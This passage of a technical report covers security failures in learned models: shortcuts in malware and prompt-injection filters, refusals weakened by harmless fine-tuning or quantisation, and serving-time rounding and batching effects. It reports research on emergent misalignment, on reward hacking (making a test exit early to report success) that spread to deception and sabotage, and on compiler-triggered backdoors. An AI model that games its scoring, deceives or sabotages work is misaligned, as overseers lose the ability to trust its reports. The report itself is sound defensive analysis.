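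Checks on the contents don't have this drawback, but they need to test the right thing. CrowdStrike's validator tested patterns against the definitions file instead of the sensor. The company now tests every new pattern file before release and has added a bounds check to the sensor. Cloudflare's new proxy already had the equivalent of a bounds check but no way to continue when the check failed. Cloudflare plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from users.

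A test of the seeding would have been more useful for Debian than a test of the output. Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have found the fault, but he was answering a suggestion about randomness tests. A developer could reset the generator, add a known seed and record the output, then repeat this with a different seed in the same process. In Debian's version the two outputs would probably have been identical, because the process number had not changed. Whoever wrote that test would need to know that RAND_add is supposed to affect the output, which is the information Roeckx was asking for.

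The check for Claude Code is the simplest of the five. SC Media's *Claude Code source code inadvertently leaked* quotes software engineer Gabriel Anhaia as saying that one wrong setting in either of two npm configuration files "can expose everything". One setting lists the files to leave out of a package, and the other lists the files to include. Listing the files to include is safer, because a new debugging file then stays out unless somebody adds it. A developer can still include the wrong directory, so it also helps to have a program inspect the finished package and block publication if it contains a source map.

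## What training leaves undetermined in a learned model

Engineers could eventually trace every failure in the previous section to a faulty line, file or setting, but a learned model has no such line. Many different sets of parameters can score equally well on the training examples, including sets the developers would not have wanted.

Write f_θ(x) for the output of a model with parameters θ on input x, and y for the right answer. Training tries to make the average loss over n examples small:

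(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. After training, developers test the model on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training. A good result is strong evidence that the model will do well on more data from that source, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on other data.

Suppose a mail filter gives each message two features: a is 1 if the message asks for a password and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if it contains a certain spelling mistake and 0 otherwise. The filter computes w_a·a + w_b·b and blocks the message if the result is above 0.5. In the training data, every fraudulent message has both features and every honest one has neither, so any two weights that add up to 1 classify every message correctly. They also do so on held-out data with the same pattern. Now suppose a fraudulent message asks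 for a password but doesn't contain the spelling mistake. A filter with w_a = 0.9 and w_b = 0.1 blocks it, but one with w_a = 0.1 and w_b = 0.9 lets it through.

More training on the same data would not help. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. Because a and b are equal in every example, both weights change by the same amount at every step. The difference between them therefore stays at its starting value, which is usually random. A filter that starts at (0.8, 0) ends at (0.9, 0.1), and one that starts at (0, 0.8) ends at (0.1, 0.9).

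The spelling mistake is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. The wider problem is underspecification, in which many models pass the same tests but behave differently in use. Training returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, much as a compiler may pick any behaviour that the source program allows.

### Identical training, different behaviour

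A model can also fail in use because relying on the wrong feature improves its accuracy on the training data. One classifier for skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The best-scoring model has to use the ink, so every copy should have the same defect. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) sets out to show that identically trained copies often have different defects.

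Their simplest example is a forecaster who fits a standard epidemic model to early case counts. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. Both β = 1.2 with D = 1 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 give 0.2, but the model predicts that about 1.5% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair and about 30% with the second.

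For large models, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same system repeatedly and changed only something arbitrary, usually the random seed, a number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. They confirmed that the copies tied on the ordinary test and then compared them on stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and 30 of BiT, a larger one whose copies shared their early training and differed only in the last stage. These are the mean accuracies, with standard deviations across copies in brackets:

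| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ImageNet) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to its accuracy on corrupted ones. Accuracy varied much less on images with changed brightness or unusual settings. Copies with similar average accuracy still disagreed on individual images. Two copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary images and 51% of those in unusual settings, though models that get three out of four images wrong would often disagree anyway.

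Newer and larger models still have the problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser to 460 hours of clean recordings with six seeds. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the share of words it got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points across seeds. On Common Voice, a different collection, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the first collection did worst on the second.

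All six runs started from the same parameters, so the seed could affect only dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, and the order of the examples. Disabling dropout left 78% of the variation in the main measure of how unequally the recogniser served ethnic groups. The order of the examples is therefore probably the main cause, although Ginjala and colleagues did not control for small differences in how the processors added numbers.

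More data may make results depend less on the seed. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed mattered more than a major design choice in only 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. But the main measure had varied more at 460 hours than at 100, so quantity alone does not explain the improvement. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that language models trained from different seeds diverge and then slowly converge again. Larger models converge again faster, while small ones never do, and agreement is weaker on rare words than on common ones.

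Developers can also try to remove the disagreement between models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes correcting examples that no good model gets right, using extra data to repair biases near a particular input, and adjusting pairs of models that disagree. These methods need suitable examples, which developers often lack for conditions they failed to anticipate. Training several copies and stress-testing each is more expensive, but it at least shows which behaviours training leaves undetermined.

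### Shortcuts in models that guard something

Shortcuts matter most for security when a model decides what to let through. Some malware detectors read a program's raw bytes and learn which ones matter. Compilers leave unused gaps, called slack bytes, between the sections of a Windows program, and these should have no bearing on whether the program is malicious. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) divided responsibility for a detector's output among the bytes of each file. In harmless files, slack bytes received 26% of the total in one detector and 41% in another, compared with 54% and 48% for the program's code. In malware, slack bytes received 9% and 11%.

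The detectors may therefore have learned that certain gaps suggest a harmless file. If so, a malware author might evade detection by changing the gaps, which doesn't change what the program does. The evidence is preliminary, though. Perasso and colleagues used 420 files, and all the harmless ones came from a single fresh installation of Windows 11. They also did not test how many verdicts would change if the slack bytes did.

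Evidence about filters for malicious prompts is stronger. These filters are meant to catch requests for harmful help and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The usual test takes training and test prompts from the same datasets. Fomin also left out each dataset in turn, trained on the rest, and tested on the one left out.

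With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so the chance of ranking such a pair wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a 22-fold increase.

Part of the gap arises because many of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier could label a prompt correctly by recognising its dataset's formatting. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. But accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on datasets that mixed the two kinds, so one-sided datasets do not explain the whole gap. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features, depending on the model, stopped being useful or changed direction when a dataset was missing. Several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, did not close the gap. Fomin works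 for a company that sells AI security products, but the method is easy for others to repeat.

Shortcuts can also make a filter block harmless text, which is a loss of availability. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied language models trained to resist prompt injection. Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt to test whether the models had learned to reject text because it came late. A version of Llama 3 with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The undefended model refused 4% of the second questions, and a version with another defence, SecAlign, refused 34%.

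Single words can have a similar effect. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that a model with StruQ refused documentation explaining how to "ignore whitespace differences" when comparing files, because "ignore" is common in attacks. The model wrongly refused about 70% of 61 harmless samples. Developers tried to correct such mistakes by adding harmless security documents to the training data. The resulting model accepted an instruction to override a timeout but refused one about bypassing certificate checks in a development environment. It had apparently learned a narrower shortcut, refusing text that combined a suspicious word with a security topic.

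Some filters are less sensitive than this. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested separate guard models, which classify prompts before another model answers them, on harmless prompts with one to three suspicious words. Granite, the worst of them, flagged 1.77% of prompts with one suspicious word and 10.62% of those with three. Two others flagged none. The severe cases come from particular defences, so they are poor evidence that all filters must behave this way.

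### Data that change after training

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. A shortcut that works perfectly in testing can fail when the data shift, but so can a model that has learned sensible features. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, distinguishes a change in the inputs, p(x), from a change in the right answer for a given input, p(y|x). A new compiler that changes what harmless programs look like shifts the inputs. If criminals start using a tool that only administrators used before, the right answer for the same file may change.

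*EMBER2024* (2025) provides a benchmark of more than 3.2 million files for measuring such effects. Its detector caught 94.48% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files, on test files that first appeared one to twelve weeks after the newest training file, so ordinary change over a few weeks did little harm. The detector did worse on malware that antivirus products had at first missed. Its probability of ranking a malicious file below a harmless one rose from 0.3% to 4.6%, and for PDF files from 1.2% to 22%.

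Much of the change in malware comes from malware writers altering their programs to evade detection. This report's definition excludes the resulting failures because they are adversarial, but it includes false alarms caused by changes in legitimate software. The main remedy for both, as *Trident* (2026) describes it, is for experts to periodically label a selection of new files and for developers to retrain the detector on them. This works, but it is slow and expensive.

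A change in the input data can lower a model's accuracy even when it is too small for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an image classifier on heavily noisy pictures. It was right 57% of the time when the researchers added the noise in memory, but only 10% of the time on the benchmark's published files, which stored similar pictures in compressed form. The compression, which nobody had chosen to fool the classifier, led it to label one picture of a space shuttle as a submarine.

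### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The same paper connects such ordinary errors with adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Suppose a classifier is right about a clean image but wrong about a fraction μ of copies with Gaussian noise. Each pixel value in a noisy copy changes by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. How far is the clean image from the nearest image the classifier gets wrong?

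Assume that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near the image, and call the distance to it d. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, because movement parallel to the boundary never crosses it. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so that part is a single bell-curve variable with standard deviation σ. The classifier errs when this variable exceeds d, which happens with probability

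μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore at a distance of about 0.23.

The typical length of the noise is much greater, because it adds up over all the pixel values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has n = 150,528 values, and the typical length is

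σ√n = 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8

The nearest error is thus about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Nearly all of the length of random noise lies in directions that make no difference, while an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that does. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the image, would alter each value by about 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Reducing the error rate increases the distance surprisingly little. To double the distance, to 0.47, with the same noise, a developer would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

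Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with the closest errors they could find by searching. Most images in two standard collections came close to the prediction, though some matched less well. For one picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts that error at a distance of 0.25. A search for that error found one at 0.19, and a search for any error found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

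The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality doesn't require a flat boundary, but it bounds a slightly different quantity, the median distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary gives the largest possible median distance. With the figures above, at least half the noisy images must be within 0.23 of an error, for any classifier.

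The inequality does not limit how far the clean image is from an error. A classifier could err only on images more than 38.96 away from the clean one. About 1% of noisy copies are that far away, and a typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error. But the clean image is 38.96 from its nearest error, not the 0.23 that a flat boundary would give. Inferring the clean image's distance from the noisy images therefore depends on the boundary being roughly flat.

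An exception is a classifier of handwritten digits that researchers trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. It withstood those changes better than an ordinary model, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary model. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

Errors on clean images also differ from adversarial ones. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial visual task with a known right answer for every input. Ordinary test errors were mostly hard cases near the true boundary between classes, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Allowing only changes that produced realistic images for the task removed 90% of the adversarial errors. A low error rate on clean data is therefore weak evidence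 that a model will resist attack. Errors on noisy images are a better warning, and developers can measure them before an attack.

### Refusals lost through harmless fine-tuning

Language models offered to the public are usually safety-trained to refuse harmful requests. Customers then often fine-tune these models, training them further on their own examples. If fine-tuning removes a refusal that somebody relied on to protect a system, such as a refusal to write malware, this report counts the loss as a security failure.

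In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They tested each model on 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 grade the answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect.

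Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals in current open models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models using only harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after fine-tuning on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery.

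The choice of data made a large difference, even with the same method and number of steps. These results are for seven of the models, with three seeds each:

| Harmless training data | Versions with weakened refusals | Median rise in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |

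Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) or medical exam questions generally had little effect on refusals, except in OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Compliance also varied between fine-tuned versions that differed only in their random seed, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a customer who tests one version can't assume that the next will be as safe.

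Cao and colleagues then tested whether the weakened models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier to read that distinction from the original model's internal activations, and applied it unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in every version. At the last position before the answer, the activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones. The weakened models kept a median of 38% of the original separation there, compared with 87% for the others.

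Fine-tuning changes activations at that position anyway, so a classifier for request length served as a control. It kept 58% of its separation in the weakened models and 72% in the others, a much smaller difference. The more compliance had risen, the less of the harmfulness signal remained (a rank correlation of −0.87). This is good evidence that the models still represent harmfulness but connect it less strongly to refusal. It does not prove that they use the signal the classifier reads. If the interpretation is right, repairs should strengthen that connection and need not reteach the model which requests are harmful.

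The result for mathematics problems has not held up in every study. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its refusals after training on GSM8K, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage to the same model from the same dataset. Differences in safety tests or training settings may explain the conflict. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates (larger changes at each step) and smaller batches of examples generally did more harm.

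Screening the data for harmful content can't prevent this, because the data contains none. *DataShield* (2026) proposes measuring how far each example would push the model's activations towards compliance and removing the worst ones before training. RefusalGuard is instead designed to preserve the internal structure that produces refusals. It retained much more safety than standard fine-tuning and remained competitive on the mathematics problems. Both are research methods, but a customer who uses neither can at least repeat the safety tests after every fine-tuning run.

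### Narrow training with broad effects

Weakened refusals are a fairly limited change compared with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on many unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 after training models to supply insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions that weren't about programming.

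In the control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for an innocent reason, such as a security class. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. The effect was weaker in most of the open models tested.

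Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They varied the learning schedule to look for a way to learn one narrow task equally well without the side effects. None of their strong runs both matched the training loss and behaved clearly better elsewhere. This counts against an unlucky seed as the explanation and suggests that the training data themselves encourage the defect, as with the ink around the skin lesions. But they searched only over schedules for one task, so a better solution may still exist.

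They could also predict a model's scores on the test questions after the narrow training from its activations on the same questions beforehand. Developers might eventually use this to decide which questions to test most carefully.

Training can produce a similar effect when its scoring is faulty. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a test program exit early so that it reports success. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned to reward hack in coding tasks also became more willing to deceive and to sabotage work. They had given the model information about the exploits, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen by accident.

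Ordinary safety training made that model behave well in conversation, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent. One surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable. The model still cheated on the coding tasks, but much less of the misconduct spread to other tasks. Like the innocent request for insecure code, the instruction changed what the examples implied about the model's intentions.

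## Differences between the model that was tested and the model that runs

Developers often test a language model in one form and run it in another. After training ends, engineers may still compile the model for a different chip, store its parameters in fewer bits, process several users' requests together, or change how the software picks each word. Each of these steps can slightly change the model's numbers, which sometimes changes its answer.

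### How rounding changes an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software then uses the scores to pick the next token. Suppose token A scores 10.01, token B scores 10.03, and all the others score much lower.

Many models calculate in bf16, a 16-bit number format. Between 8 and 16, the numbers that bf16 can represent are 0.0625 apart, such as 10.0 and 10.0625. If a model scores two options, A and B, very close to 10.0, with B slightly ahead, bf16 rounds both scores to 10.0 and the options tie. In the 32-bit format fp32, the gaps are about a millionth, which is small enough to keep B ahead.

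Either format works by itself, but mixing them can cause errors. Suppose one component finds the highest score in 32 bits, 10.03, and another keeps only the tokens whose 16-bit score is at least that high. B's 16-bit score is 10.0, so the second component discards B, the token that should have been chosen.

Compilation also changes the rounding. Deep learning compilers turn a model into fast code for a particular chip, partly by combining and reordering calculations. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two are algebraically equal, but a computer rounds after each operation, so the results can differ. The order of additions matters for the same reason. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008,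 which rounds to 1,010.

Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. With 4 bits, each parameter can take only sixteen values. The quantised model runs with W + E, where W is the original parameters and E is the rounding errors.

Batching means processing several requests at once. When the number of requests in a batch changes, the chip may split long sums differently and therefore round them differently. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending a large Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. At temperature zero, where the software always picks the top token, the model still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The chip gives the same results if it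 runs the same batch again, but users can't control how many other people's requests are batched with theirs.

At higher temperatures, the software draws a token at random, usually after discarding unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k tokens with the highest scores. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. A small numerical change can move a token across either cut-off.

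If rounding changes every score by at most ε, it can change the top token only when that token's lead is no more than 2ε, because at worst the top score falls by ε and the next rises by ε. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports measurements consistent with this. It compared a small model's top token at 32,640 steps when the model ran alone and in a batch of 32. The token changed at 62 steps, and in every case the lead had been under 0.05. Only 4.3% of all steps had a lead that small.

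One changed token can change the rest of the output because the model continues from it. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that changing the batch size in bf16 altered the first token for 2.1% of prompts. At the twentieth token, the two runs had different tokens for 25% of prompts. In 32-bit arithmetic, none of the recorded tokens differed.

### The tokens that Claude lost

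In 2025, rounding and a software defect together degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to December 2024, when the company noticed that Claude occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero on Google's TPU chips. Engineers deployed a workaround.

The models calculated probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the TPU compiler, XLA, was allowed by default to convert some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Because of this mismatch in precision, operations that should have picked the same token as the most likely sometimes picked different ones, and the most likely token was dropped from consideration.

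On 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), engineers deployed sampling code rewritten to fix the precision problem. They also removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a second defect, in the approximate top-k operation that the software used to save time. This operation was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. Whether it failed depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

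Anthropic confirmed that the defect affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports consistent with the defect. It never reproduced the problem on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries each change on a small group first. These checks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark answer can still be correct. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Two other faults overlapped with this one, so users reported different symptoms on different platforms. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into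 English answers. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them.

Anthropic reported that the quality of answers suffered, but did not report that a safety check had failed. The incident is therefore at most a mild security failure, in the sense that users could not count on correct service.

The same mechanism could do more damage to a guard model that reads a prompt and answers with a single token, "safe" or "unsafe". If the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 99.9% and the software drops the most likely token, the answer becomes "safe". Ordinary rounding errors change only close decisions, but a defect like this can reverse the most confident ones. A chat model that lost the first word of a refusal might still refuse in other words, whereas a guard model has no later tokens in which to correct its answer.

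### Unmodified models and their compilers

The approximate top-k operation was defective, like the miscompilations in conventional compilers described earlier. Deep learning compilers also change a model's numbers when they work as designed. Write M(x) for the original model's scores on input x and C(x) for the compiled model's. Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards that a compiler might meet:

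- The scores are identical, M(x) = C(x), for every input.
- The top-scoring label is the same for every input.
- The top-scoring label is the same for every input that somebody tested.

The researchers compiled three image classifiers with three compilers, for both a CPU and a GPU, and compared the results on 100 random test images. The scores always differed, but by less than a millionth, and the label never changed. The compilers therefore met the last standard but not the first.

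In the study's main experiment, the researchers altered models to exploit rounding by unmodified compilers. A hidden trigger had no effect before compilation but controlled the label afterwards, with a success rate near 100%. This report's definition excludes the experiment because it is an attack.

The result for unmodified models is more relevant here. The researchers compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They adjusted the pixels of ordinary images until a model's top two scores were almost equal, then checked whether compilation changed the label. If it did, they replaced as many pixels as possible with random values while keeping the label change in at least 80% of trials. They succeeded for 31 of the 100 models.

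Chen and colleagues call the remaining pixels natural backdoor triggers. That name is too strong, because nobody planted them, they cover a large part of the image, and there is little reason to trust either label when a model scores two almost equally. The experiment shows that many popular models fail the second standard on inputs that random testing would almost certainly miss, though it doesn't show that ordinary photographs change label. An attacker with a copy of the model could search for such inputs in the same way.

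### Quantisation and refusals

Phones and laptops often run 4-bit copies of chat models, which other people may have made from the version that the developer tested. Whoever makes such a copy usually checks that it still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that is enough, using 51 combinations of six models and various formats. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality score held steady or improved. These are four of the nine, and AWQ and GPTQ are common methods of 4-bit quantisation:

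| Model and method | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Not every format did this. The refusal rate, as judged by another language model, changed by at most 3 points in versions with roughly 5 to 8 bits per parameter. The same was true of Q4_K_M, a popular format for running models at home, although one of its six versions failed other checks.

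*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three small models in their default 4-bit form and found that quantisation can also make a model refuse more. When given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B instead complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round refusals), down from 45.0%. It also refused more innocent requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

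The size of the first result is uncertain. Qwen2.5-3B's increase was 6 points according to an automated judge and 19 points according to Kaya's own labels, the latter with a margin of error from 6 to 33.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. When he shuffled the rounding errors E, or replaced them with random noise of equal size, the average effect was close to zero. When he used W + aE and varied a, the effect grew roughly in proportion to a, and the estimate changed sign when a was −1. This is good evidence that the pattern of rounding errors matters, at least in these two models. With half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, but its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points, a change that a routine quality check would probably have missed.

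The pattern may also explain why studies disagree. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B fell 22.7 points, while Kaya's AWQ version showed no significant change in compliance. The two studies used different prompts and made their copies with different software, so a result for "AWQ" or "4-bit" in general is weak evidence about a particular file.

A quantised model can also control access. Leguillier, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification*, studied models that check a person's identity by voice. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the model wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. For the smaller model, it rose only from 1.23% to 1.28% at 4 bits, but reached 1.46% at 2 bits. The harmful changes were concentrated near the acceptance threshold. Unlike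 the chat copies, these models had been retrained to tolerate quantisation, which may explain why the loss was so small.

Close decisions are more common on unfamiliar data. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small decision-making model, the margin was below one for 4% of items from a familiar family and 59% of items from public datasets. A quantised model that passes tests on familiar examples may therefore change many more of its decisions on unfamiliar ones.

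### Batches, refusals and monitors

Batching affects refusals much less than quantisation does. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) first scored results automatically, which suggested that batching changed 0.51% of results on safety tests and 0.14% on tests of ability. A manual review of 63 apparent changes found that only 17 were real. Many of the others were refusals in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, though it depends on one reviewer's judgement.

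The apparent bias towards safety tests also disappeared in a larger comparison of 15 models. Some models' answers never changed, while the most fragile model's answers changed on 2.39% of safety tests. Overall, 159 changes were from compliance to refusal and 81 were the other way.

A further experiment tested whether a model's answers depend on which other requests share the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could only have detected a change of 4.7 points or more. Of the 31 changes observed, 28 were towards unsafe answers. This imbalance is a reason to repeat the experiment at a larger scale, but there are too few cases to act on.

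Some developers also monitor models with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Khatri ran the same probes under different batch sizes and number formats, and only 0.076% of their classifications of prompts changed. Classifications of generated text changed more often, but mainly because the text had changed. At the twentieth token, 12.9% of classifications differed where the runs had produced different tokens, compared with 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched. The changes went in both directions about equally. These results are reassuring for monitors that read prompts, but the probes detected spam and the tone of film reviews, and decisions about harmful requests may be closer to the threshold.

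### Making the running model match the tested one

Exact operations remove some faults. Anthropic replaced the approximate top-k operation with an exact one after finding that the exact version was no longer prohibitively slow, and moved some other operations to 32 bits. An exact top-k does not undo the changes that quantisation or batching make to the scores it receives. Running the whole model in 32 bits would remove nearly all the batch effects, but it takes twice the memory of bf16. Khatri had to move two of his three models to a larger GPU to do it.

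Batch-invariant kernels are a more practical remedy for the effects of batching. A kernel is a small program that runs on the chip, and a batch-invariant one adds numbers in the same order however many requests are processed together. When Thinking Machines Lab used these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had seemed sensitive to batching, and 22 changed with standard kernels but none with batch-invariant ones.

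The main drawback of batch-invariant kernels is speed. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with them. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell by 56% when a single request in a batch needed repeatable results, because every other request then had to use the slower kernels too. It proposes generating text quickly and checking it afterwards. *MarginGate* (2026) would check only the steps where the leading tokens are close, since the changes happen there. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, has nevertheless adopted batch-invariant kernels, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

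The kernels help security mainly by making tests more informative, because a tester on the same hardware gets the answer that a user would get. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that they don't guarantee the same answer on another type of GPU. Repeatable answers may also be wrong, since a quantised model that has lost its refusals will reliably comply with requests it should refuse.

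Somebody still has to test the compiled, quantised model. Kaya recommends comparing each version with its original on the same prompts, and also with an 8-bit copy to show how much changes by chance. His 8-bit copies changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate, so a few different answers are poor evidence that quantisation has weakened a model. But individual changes can matter for a filter even if the overall rate stays the same, because an attacker needs only one prompt to get through.

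Detecting rare changes takes a large test, just as detecting rare crashes takes a large first stage in a rollout. If batching has an independent 0.16% chance of changing each answer, a test of 500 prompts has about a 45% chance of showing no changes.

Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which could also catch errors that testing the model file alone would miss, such as requests going to the wrong servers. These evaluations should check safety as well as quality. They should also run during both busy and quiet periods, because batch sizes change with load and the top-k defect appeared only at certain batch sizes.

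## Models that write code, choose packages and act for users

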